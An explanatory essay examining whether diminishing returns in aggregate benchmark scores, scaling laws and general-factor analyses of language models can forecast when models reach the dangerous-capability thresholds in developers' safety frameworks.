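# Do diminishing returns in aggregate benchmark scores predict when AI models reach dangerous capability thresholds?

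## The inference from benchmark trends to dangerous abilities

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Over the past several years, developers have made these models larger, and the larger models have done better on most tests. The models have also become better at some dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's computer systems. Developers and governments want to know in advance when a model will reach a dangerous level of ability, because safeguards take time to build.

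In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that general ability rose steeply up to about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and only gradually beyond thirty billion. Some people infer from these diminishing gains per added parameter that dangerous abilities are further off. Others see a steady trend over time in the same kind of test scores and use it to predict when dangerous abilities will arrive.

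### Parameters, compute and test scores

A parameter is a weight or bias in the model's neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts all the parameters to reduce the error in the model's predictions. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, has about 1.56 billion.

Parameters are only one measure of what goes into a model. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used in training, depends on the amount of training text as well as the size of the model. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord puts training compute at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, or roughly seventy times more at each step. Inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question or do a task, also matters. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, solved more competition mathematics problems when it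 had more compute for each answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A well-known example, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to clinical medicine. No benchmark covers everything, so people combine a model's results on many of them into one number, an aggregate score. The simplest aggregate is an average. More elaborate ones, such as Ilić and Gignac's "general ability", estimate a single underlying ability that would account for the whole pattern of results.

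### Hazardous capabilities and capability thresholds

A hazardous capability is an ability, such as automating cyber attacks or helping to make biological weapons, that could contribute to severe harm. A capability threshold is a level of such an ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Twelve companies have published such policies since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a policy should state that if a measured indicator of risk reaches its threshold, a matching safeguard must be in place, and that a developer that cannot provide the safeguard should pause.

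Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI, for example, tracks a few areas, including cybersecurity, in which new abilities could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack through them, given suitable tools and access but no step-by-step human direction. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold. The definition may yet change, because OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

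The example concerns one particular ability and doesn't mention general intelligence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people revised. They add that a system well short of general intelligence could still be dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion. They also distinguish when a model first has an ability, probably inside the company that made it, from when the ability comes into wide use. The earlier date is usually the one that matters for safety.

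### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People use "diminishing returns" to mean a smaller gain from each additional unit of input, a score that flattens because it is near the top of its test, or slower progress per calendar year. Any one of these can happen without the other two.

The economist Scott Sumner had the gain per unit of input in mind in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, a post of November 2024. Someone who had fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics books, he suggested, would not even double their knowledge by reading a hundred more. Whether returns diminish in this sense depends on the unit. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gives a convenient case, a set of 41 open models that researchers tested on whether they could keep track of a character's mistaken belief. Each tenfold increase in parameters went with about 8 percentage points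 more accuracy. The fit was loose (the best model had 13 billion parameters and beat others more than twice its size), but the fitted line shows the arithmetic well. If accuracy is

A = a + b · log₁₀(N),

where N is the number of parameters and b is 8 points, then going from 0.3 to 3 billion parameters adds 8 points, or about 3 points per added billion. Going from 3 to 30 billion also adds 8 points, but that is only 0.3 points per added billion. Count by doublings instead and the gain is about 2.4 points every time. So the same line shows sharply diminishing returns per billion parameters and constant returns per doubling. A relationship of this shape is log-linear.

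A benchmark score can flatten because of the test while the model's ability keeps rising. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) treats a score as a function of the model's underlying ability, the test version, the prompting method, the inference budget and the scoring method, plus some error. Suppose the share of correct answers follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in ability. A one-unit rise in ability from the middle of the curve lifts the score from 50% to 73%, but the same rise from three units above the middle lifts it only from 95% to 98%. MMLU scores have moved some way along such a curve. Sarma and colleagues report about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 and over 86% for several models by 2024, with human experts at roughly 90%.

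Scores at the bottom of a scale hide differences in capability in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, poses a similar problem. Lower is better, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers. No model can reach the theoretical minimum, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows where the real floor lies. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow near that floor while each smaller gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, ability would grow faster as the perplexity curve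 flattens.

Progress per calendar year depends on the gain per unit of input and the speed at which developers add input. Forethought cites estimates that the compute behind leading models has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together, these increase "effective" compute about twelvefold a year. If a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, then at this rate it rises by about 1.08b points every year without slowing, even though each added operation contributes less. Measured progress can be similarly steady. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts many tests of different difficulty on a joint scale, so that no one test's ceiling dominates, and on that scale the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year.

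Progress per year can also slow while the return on each unit of input stays the same. OpenAI states in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. A pause like that lowers the gain per year but doesn't change how much a given amount of training would achieve.

### Gwern's stricter sense

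Sumner wrote his post after Bloomberg reported that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that three leading developers were seeing diminishing returns. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that diminishing returns, in the ordinary sense of the term, could not be news. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," he wrote, adding that developers had measured how fast they diminished and used this to design their models.

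The measurements he meant are the scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's inputs and its prediction error. In simplified form the error, or loss, L falls as a power of training compute C:

L = k · C^(−κ).

In the 2020 results that Forethought discusses, κ is about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The loss falls by only about 11%, but the reduction is predictable.

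Gwern thinks the diminishing returns that matter are results worse than an extrapolation of the known scaling laws, and his short note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* defines the term this way. On the figures above, a tenfold increase in compute that cut the loss by 5% would show diminishing returns in this sense, but one that cut it by 11% would not. He seems to have used the phrase like this for some time. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wrote that GPT-3's vast increase in size "did not run into diminishing or negative returns", which can only be true if the baseline is not a constant gain per parameter.

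The distinction makes a disappointing model harder to interpret. Gwern listed several possible explanations for the Bloomberg story. The training run might have failed, or the model might have trained normally but predicted text less well than the scaling law implied. It might have predicted text as well as expected without doing better on benchmarks, or done better on benchmarks without users noticing. Or the developer might have scaled up less than before. If it used ten times the compute of the previous model, when earlier generations had used closer to a hundred times, the improvement would be modest even if every scaling law held. Gwern argued that these explanations have different implications for what comes next, and that the reports were too vague to choose between them.

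### The argument as premises

The reassuring version of the argument is that diminishing returns mean dangerous capability thresholds are far off. Sumner made only part of this argument. He concluded that general superintelligence might arrive more slowly than its proponents expect, but left open whether that was good news, since the answer depends on how much weight one gives to the risks. The full argument, applied to particular dangerous abilities, needs five premises.

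1. Each further unit of parameters or training compute adds less to models' aggregate scores than the unit before. (The link from size and compute to scores.)
2. A smaller rise in the aggregate score reflects a smaller rise in general ability. (The link from scores to general ability.)
3. Hazardous capabilities rise in step with general ability, so they slow down when it does. (The link from general ability to particular abilities.)
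4. The thresholds in developers' policies lie well above what present models can do. (The link from particular abilities to thresholds.)
5. Developers will not add inputs fast enough to make up for the smaller gain from each unit. (The link from inputs to the calendar.)

Therefore models will not reach the thresholds for a long time.

The fifth premise often goes unstated. Without it, the argument shows at most that thresholds are expensive to reach, and developers may still reach them soon if spending grows quickly.

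The forecasting form can start from the very same scores. Suppose again that a score rises by b points with each tenfold increase in compute, and that compute grows tenfold every so many years. Plotted against compute the score flattens. Plotted against time it is a straight line, and a straight line invites extension. Costa describes the usual procedure as choosing an indicator, estimating how fast it changes, and solving for the date at which it crosses a threshold. Applied to an aggregate score, the procedure has these premises:

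1. The aggregate score of the best models has risen at a regular rate over time. (The link from inputs, and the calendar, to scores.)
2. The score has meant the same thing throughout, although harder benchmarks have replaced easier ones. (The link from scores to general ability.)
3. The trend will continue at least until the forecast date. (The link from inputs to scores, projected forward.)
4. Some known level of the aggregate corresponds to the hazardous capability that a threshold describes. (The links from general ability to particular abilities, and from those to thresholds.)

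Therefore models will reach the threshold at about the time when the extended trend reaches that level.

In symbols, if the score is S₀ at time t₀ and rises by g a year, and the threshold corresponds to a score of S\*, the crossing date is

t\* = t₀ + (S\* − S₀) / g.

The accuracy of the forecast date depends on S\*. On a scale that rises by 0.55 units a year, setting the threshold 0.55 units too low, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, brings the forecast forward by a year. Someone also has to choose S\*, because thresholds are described in words. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often use terms such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

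Developers already reason in roughly this way, though often from a narrower score. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to continue this trend and planned as though each new one could reach the "High" cybersecurity level of its framework. Because this kind of forecast starts from a hacking score, it doesn't depend on a link between general ability and hacking ability. It still depends on the trend continuing and on the score corresponding to the threshold.

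*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) contains a proposal that lies between the two. It concerns uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. Trials with human subjects can take months, so the proposal is to run them on some models and then fit an equation of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where U is the uplift, each BM is a public benchmark score, and each β is the weight that best fits the completed trials. For a new version of a model, evaluators would compute U from its benchmark scores alone and return to human trials for spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passes a threshold set beforehand. Here each benchmark keeps its own weight, and the weights for biological risk may differ from those for hacking.

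## How scores respond to model size, training compute and inference compute

Each further unit of training compute improves a model less, and the cleanest measurements of this decline are of prediction loss. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 nats (natural-log units). Benchmarks instead measure whether a model gets the answer right, so the argument that diminishing returns are reassuring holds only if improvements in loss and in accuracy slow down together.

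### The scaling law for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one input limited performance, the loss fell as a power of that input. The exponent was about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens of text, and 0.050 for compute split optimally between the two. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%, as long as the model had plenty of text to learn from.

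This form can't hold for ever, because it lets the loss fall to zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the work to images, video and mathematics and added a floor:

L = L∞ + A·C^(−b).

Here C is training compute, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A·C^(−b) is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can still remove.

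With b = 0.05, the 11% cut from each tenfold increase in compute now applies only to the reducible part of the loss. Suppose the loss is 2.0 nats, of which 1.5 is the floor. The first tenfold increase reduces the remaining 0.5 nats to about 0.446, and the second reduces it to about 0.397, so the whole loss falls by less than 3% each time. Halving the reducible part would take 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute. The derivative of the loss with respect to C is −bA·C^(−b−1), so after a tenfold increase in compute, one more operation lowers the loss by only about an eleventh as much as before.

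The 11% figure is rough. It is based on an exponent of 0.05, which comes from fits that leave out the floor because Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of it for natural language, even from the largest models of the time. In images, video and mathematics, where they could estimate a floor, the compute exponents ranged from 0.10 to 0.19. An exponent of 0.15 would remove about 29% of the reducible loss with each tenfold increase in compute.

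### More parameters without more text

Kaplan and colleagues warned that returns diminish quickly if either the number of parameters or the amount of training text grows while the other stays fixed. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text. Developers who followed this advice put most of their extra compute into model size. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

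That turned out to be far too little text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. Training compute is about 6ND. If a developer holds D fixed and keeps adding parameters, the middle term shrinks towards zero but the last one stays where it was, and the loss can never go below E + B/D^β. The fits implied that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times, whereas the 2020 results implied 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text.

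Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, across a wide range of tasks. A 2022 chart of scores against parameters would have shown returns disappearing somewhere above 70 billion parameters because the larger models had been trained on too little text.

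Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, repeated the fit of the formula, found problems with the published estimates, and obtained values that match the data better. Their values also agree with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods, so the advice to scale parameters and text equally still stands.

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer that expects many users also cares about the cost of each answer, which is lower for a smaller model. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), this has led developers to train small models on much more text than the rule suggests, and such models can match or beat larger ones. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was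 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or over 200 per parameter. Since then, a model's size has been a poor guide to how much training it received.

### From loss to correct answers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compared models' accuracy on two hard benchmarks with their estimated training compute (Denain, 2025, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than about 10²⁴ FLOP scored near chance or worse, in some cases because they misread the format. Above that, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the rise was about 17 points, with much more scatter.

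If the scaling law held over this range, each tenfold increase reduced the loss by slightly less than the one before. Accuracy on GPQA stayed near chance at first while the loss fell, then rose by a constant amount with each tenfold increase while the reductions in loss kept shrinking.

One reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most text doesn't require the ability that a particular benchmark tests. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) formalizes this by assuming that a model learns discrete skills one at a time, starting with the most often used. If the k-th skill is needed in a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the reducible loss after n skills falls roughly as n^(−α), a smooth power law. With α = 0.05, the thousandth skill lowers the loss by about 1/126 as much as the tenth does. This difference comes entirely from how often each skill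 is needed, and a rarely needed skill could still be the one that matters for a test or an attack. Real models may not learn in such tidy units, but the arithmetic shows that improvements in loss can shrink while a model keeps learning new skills steadily.

Success on tasks with many steps can also keep rising steadily while gains in per-step accuracy shrink. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task about 13% of the time. At 99% it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.5% about 61%. The second improvement in per-step accuracy is half the size of the first, but each raises the completion rate by about 24 points.

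There is experimental evidence for this kind of gap, though it comes from image models. Henighan and colleagues trained image-generation models of increasing size, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrower task) to classify photographs. Classification kept improving along a power law even at sizes where the generative loss had nearly reached its floor. They suggested that the last few bits of loss may contain important information about meaning.

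A lower loss can also improve task performance less than expected. In the same paper's mathematics experiments, larger models did better overall, but their success on problems harder than those in training depended almost entirely on how well they did on the training problems, and size gave no further help. Success on a particular task may therefore rise faster or slower than the curve of loss against compute suggests, so researchers have to measure it directly.

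Epoch AI's table of models also shows scatter that comes from inputs other than size and compute. It lists two of Meta's models at 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 (2023) used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 25% on GPQA Diamond, and Llama 3 (2024) used about ten times as much and scored 38%. That 13-point rise, with no change in size, is close to the trend line's 12 points. DeepSeek-V2 (2024) scored 42% with about 10²⁴ FLOP, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with roughly twenty times as much.

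### The slowdown reports of 2024 and the models that followed

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Bloomberg's report on Orion was one of several in November 2024 to suggest that the returns to pretraining were falling. The Information reported that improvements in OpenAI's GPT models were slowing and that the company was changing strategy in response. Some OpenAI employees had told its reporters that Orion improved on its predecessor by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion was better at language but perhaps no better at coding, according to the passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, said results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Reuters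 also listed other obstacles, including the exhaustion of easily accessible data, power shortages, and the hardware failures to which large training runs were prone.

Many readers took this as the end of fast progress. Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* of mounting evidence that the era of explosive growth might be ending. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "There is no wall", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he expected scaling to continue because he had seen it continue before. Both had a financial stake in whether progress continued. Platformer noted that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time, but also thought some people at Anthropic would have been relieved by a slowdown and would have said so.

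By then OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model. Developers make such models by applying reinforcement learning (RL) to a pretrained model: the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The finished model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Toby Ord, whose essay *The Scaling Paradox* supplied the compute figures for earlier GPT models, examined OpenAI's chart of o1's results in *How Well Does RL Scale?* According to Ord, RL at this stage used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. He found that it raised scores noticeably even when the length of the reasoning stayed the same, but that most of the gain came from making much longer reasoning worthwhile, about thirty times longer in his example.

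OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) called it the company's largest model, one that worked "without reasoning", and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. OpenAI did not disclose its size, but outside estimates in Fortune (2025) were 4 or 5 trillion parameters, against perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The benefit of the extra scale varied by benchmark. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% and beat OpenAI's reasoning models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it scored 38%, against about 31% for the older GPT-4o and 61% for the much smaller reasoning model o3-mini, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5*. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o.

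Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that GPT-4.5 was a failure of scaling. He said the company projects each new model's performance from all its earlier ones, and that GPT-4.5 fitted the expected pattern, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow provided an outside check using Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta released eight text-only models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, within eight months. Training methods had little time to improve, so the trend across the models roughly isolates the effect of pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, landed on that trend or slightly above it.

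This is decent evidence that returns didn't collapse, but weaker evidence that they stayed the same. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4 and should have gained from better training methods as well as more compute. It only just reached the trend expected from compute alone, so it may have fallen a little short of what the two together should have produced.

OpenAI then changed course. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL) on a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that continuing the pattern of earlier GPT generations would have meant about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. Josh You of Epoch AI suggested to Transformer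 that OpenAI had been dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

GPT-5 was more capable than its predecessor but used less training compute. Pretraining without much RL had become an inefficient use of compute for improving coding and mathematics, even though the returns to pretraining itself had held up fairly well.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to go back to using more training compute than its predecessors. The firmest public figures for 2026 are for companies' total spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they can't be used to work out the size of any single training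 run. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### How much of one kind of compute replaces another

Developers can now raise scores by adding compute to pretraining, to RL or to each answer, and Ord has tried to work out how their effects compare. With o1, OpenAI published one chart of accuracy against RL compute and another against inference compute, both for AIME, a competition mathematics exam. The compute axes were logarithmic and OpenAI had removed their numbers, but each covered about a factor of 100. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope half as steep. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

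OpenAI's later results fit this. As RL compute rose about 10,000-fold in total across o1 and its successor o3, accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. On two other benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its scores, which would be expected if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute.

To include pretraining in the comparison, Ord used two earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in inference compute.

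| Gain | Pretraining compute | Inference compute | RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 20% to 80% on AIME | no estimate | 100× | 10,000× |
| One GPT generation, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

The bottom row is much less certain than the top one. Ord calls it an educated guess, and it is the product of two rough conversions. Almost all the RL evidence comes from a single company, and much of it comes from one mathematics exam, with scores in the middle of an S-shaped curve, where accuracy changes fastest.

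### Ord's case that every step costs exponentially more

Ord argues that RL has succeeded so far despite its inefficiency because developers started with very little of it. If pretraining costs P and RL costs rP, training costs P(1 + r) in total. Raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 increases RL tenfold but raises the total only from 1.01P to 1.1P. Raising r from 1 to 10 also increases RL tenfold, but it raises the total from 2P to 11P, or 5.5 times. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested in July 2025 that the company had already reached r = 1. Ord estimated that by October developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the whole cost by about a million. He calculated that for Grok 4 this would take five years of the world's electricity.

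That would leave inference as the main way to keep turning compute into better results. A company pays for pretraining once, but it pays for thirty times as much reasoning every time somebody uses the model at that level. In another essay, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues that the cost of running AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. He also thinks that inference gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent.

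In a February comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord wrote that all kinds of compute scaling bring steady gains, but that these gains come from exponentially growing inputs and are "naturally time-limited" because the inputs can't grow like that forever. This bears on the fifth premise of the reassuring argument, that developers won't add inputs fast enough to make up for smaller returns. Ord gives good reasons to expect that premise to become true at some point, but he doesn't show that it is true yet, and the spending figures for 2026 suggest that it isn't.

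### Better algorithms and cheaper computation

The most important reply is that the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. Denain found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older models trained with the same amount of compute. If effective compute keeps growing about twelvefold a year, a hundredfold increase, the size of a step between GPT generations, takes a little under two years. It would take over three years with compute growth alone, and over four with algorithmic progress alone. Even Ord's millionfold increase in RL compute would take between five and six years at the combined rate, though nobody has established that algorithmic progress is as fast in RL.

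The share of past progress that came from algorithms is uncertain. Besiroglu estimated that algorithmic improvements doubled effective compute about every eight months, while actual compute doubled every five or six months. He therefore credited compute with perhaps two thirds of the gains between 2014 and 2023. He warned that the error bars were large, and the estimate leaves out post-training. In a more recent, informal comparison, a commenter on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimated that two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining compute, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. After allowing for differences in the models' design, they put the gap at 70 to 140 times.

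However, algorithmic progress depends partly on compute. If developers find better methods by running large numbers of experiments, as OpenAI's use of its compute in 2024 suggests, slower compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too. The twelvefold figure might then overstate progress once budgets stop growing.

Prices and hardware are relevant to Ord's worry about inference. Epoch AI judged in its 2025 round-up that abilities first seen in leading models will likely be widely available within a year, partly because open models that run on a personal computer are only slightly behind the best ones. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Part of the growth in agent capacity came from adding chips, but the ratio between the two figures, about 1.8, reflects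 chips with better memory and communication, which do more agent work for the same arithmetic. This yearly gain is useful but small compared with the hundredfold increases in inference that produced the big jumps in accuracy.

Another response accepts that costs are rising but questions whether this matters. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* read OpenAI as claiming that the value of better models also grows exponentially, so revenue can pay for each larger round of compute. The participant found this argument imprecise, and it assumes that customers will keep paying. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of threshold effects, where a single $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query can't. It suggests that high inference costs will probably limit widespread use, but is uncertain whether they limit what a model can do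 at its best.

An attacker who wants to break into one valuable computer system may need to succeed only once, and may be able to pay for more reasoning than ordinary users could afford. If testers give a model only a small inference budget, its score could understate what a well-funded attacker would get from the same model without further training.

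## The general factor in benchmark scores and its link to model size

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. A model that answers more law questions correctly than other models will probably solve more arithmetic problems too, even though the two tests have little in common. The reassuring argument relies on this pattern when it treats a slowdown in aggregate scores as a slowdown in general ability. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind it. Researchers now apply psychologists' methods to language models.

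### How researchers extract a general factor

Researchers make a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. If all the correlations are positive, the table has what psychologists call a positive manifold. Human test results have one too, with an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50.

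One way to condense the table is principal component analysis. It rescales each column to the same spread and finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most from one model to the next, which statisticians call the first principal component. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, this component accounts for a share of the total variance equal to

(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K.

The first principal component explains 10% of the variance in ten uncorrelated tests, 55% if every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and 82% if every pair correlates at 0.8. Reporting a large first component is therefore mostly another way of reporting high correlations.

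Factor analysis instead assumes that a hidden ability g contributes to every score:

score on test i = λᵢ · g + (whatever is specific to test i).

The loading λᵢ measures how strongly test i depends on g, and the average squared loading is the share of variance that g explains. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, each loading is about 0.71 and the share is 50%. Principal component analysis would give 55%, because it doesn't separate each test's own noise from the shared variance. Shares from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

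Neither method can explain why the scores move together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the correlation between scores from the claim that a single capacity causes it. Spearman believed in such a capacity, but Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on a different but overlapping set of many small abilities. Language models' scores could also move together because the models learn from much the same internet text, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, or because developers work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks.

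### One factor across 591 models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Many entries were slight variations on one another, so they removed those that looked redundant and kept 591. The scores came from twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Nine were from MMLU, and the others were HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible way for a short scene to continue), Winogrande (working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to) and GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems).

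The correlations between tests were all positive, averaging 0.73 and ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a model with a general factor behind all twelve tests and one extra factor behind the knowledge and reading tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. A set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions had the highest loading on it, 0.96.

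The factor looks so strong partly because the tests are long, which makes the scores less noisy than human scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The choice of tests also matters, because three of the twelve were sets of general-knowledge questions from MMLU that correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac accept that a narrow range of tests may have inflated the share.

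They then compared each model's score on the general factor with its parameter count across 577 models with known counts, after excluding two very large ones. The correlation was 0.54, so size accounted statistically for about 29% of the variance in general ability. A smoothed curve through the models below 80 billion parameters rose sharply from 0.1 billion to about 10 billion, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose gradually but steadily beyond 30 billion. Only ten models were larger than 80 billion, too few to extend the curve.

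The knowledge and reading factor had a much weaker link to size, with a correlation of 0.11. It rose until about 10 to 15 billion parameters, wavered and dipped slightly up to 45 billion, and had essentially no relationship with size after that. The knowledge tests depend on both factors, and this one contains only what the general factor leaves unexplained. The flat line therefore means that larger models' knowledge scores still rose, but only about as much as their general ability would predict.

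### The same curve on a logarithmic axis

Ilić and Gignac plotted size on a linear axis, where each added billion parameters takes up the same width. Suppose general ability actually rose by one unit with every tenfold increase in parameters and never slowed. The gains over the ranges they describe would be:

| Parameters (billions) | Gain in units | Gain per added billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10 | 2.00 | 0.202 |
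| 10 to 20 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 20 to 30 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 30 to 80 | 0.43 | 0.009 |

Going from 0.1 to 10 billion parameters takes two tenfold increases, while going from 10 to 80 billion takes only 0.9 of one. Each tenfold increase brings the same gain, so the gain per added billion parameters is about sixteen times smaller in the second range. On a linear axis, this would look like a steep rise followed by a gradual one, which is most of what Ilić and Gignac saw.

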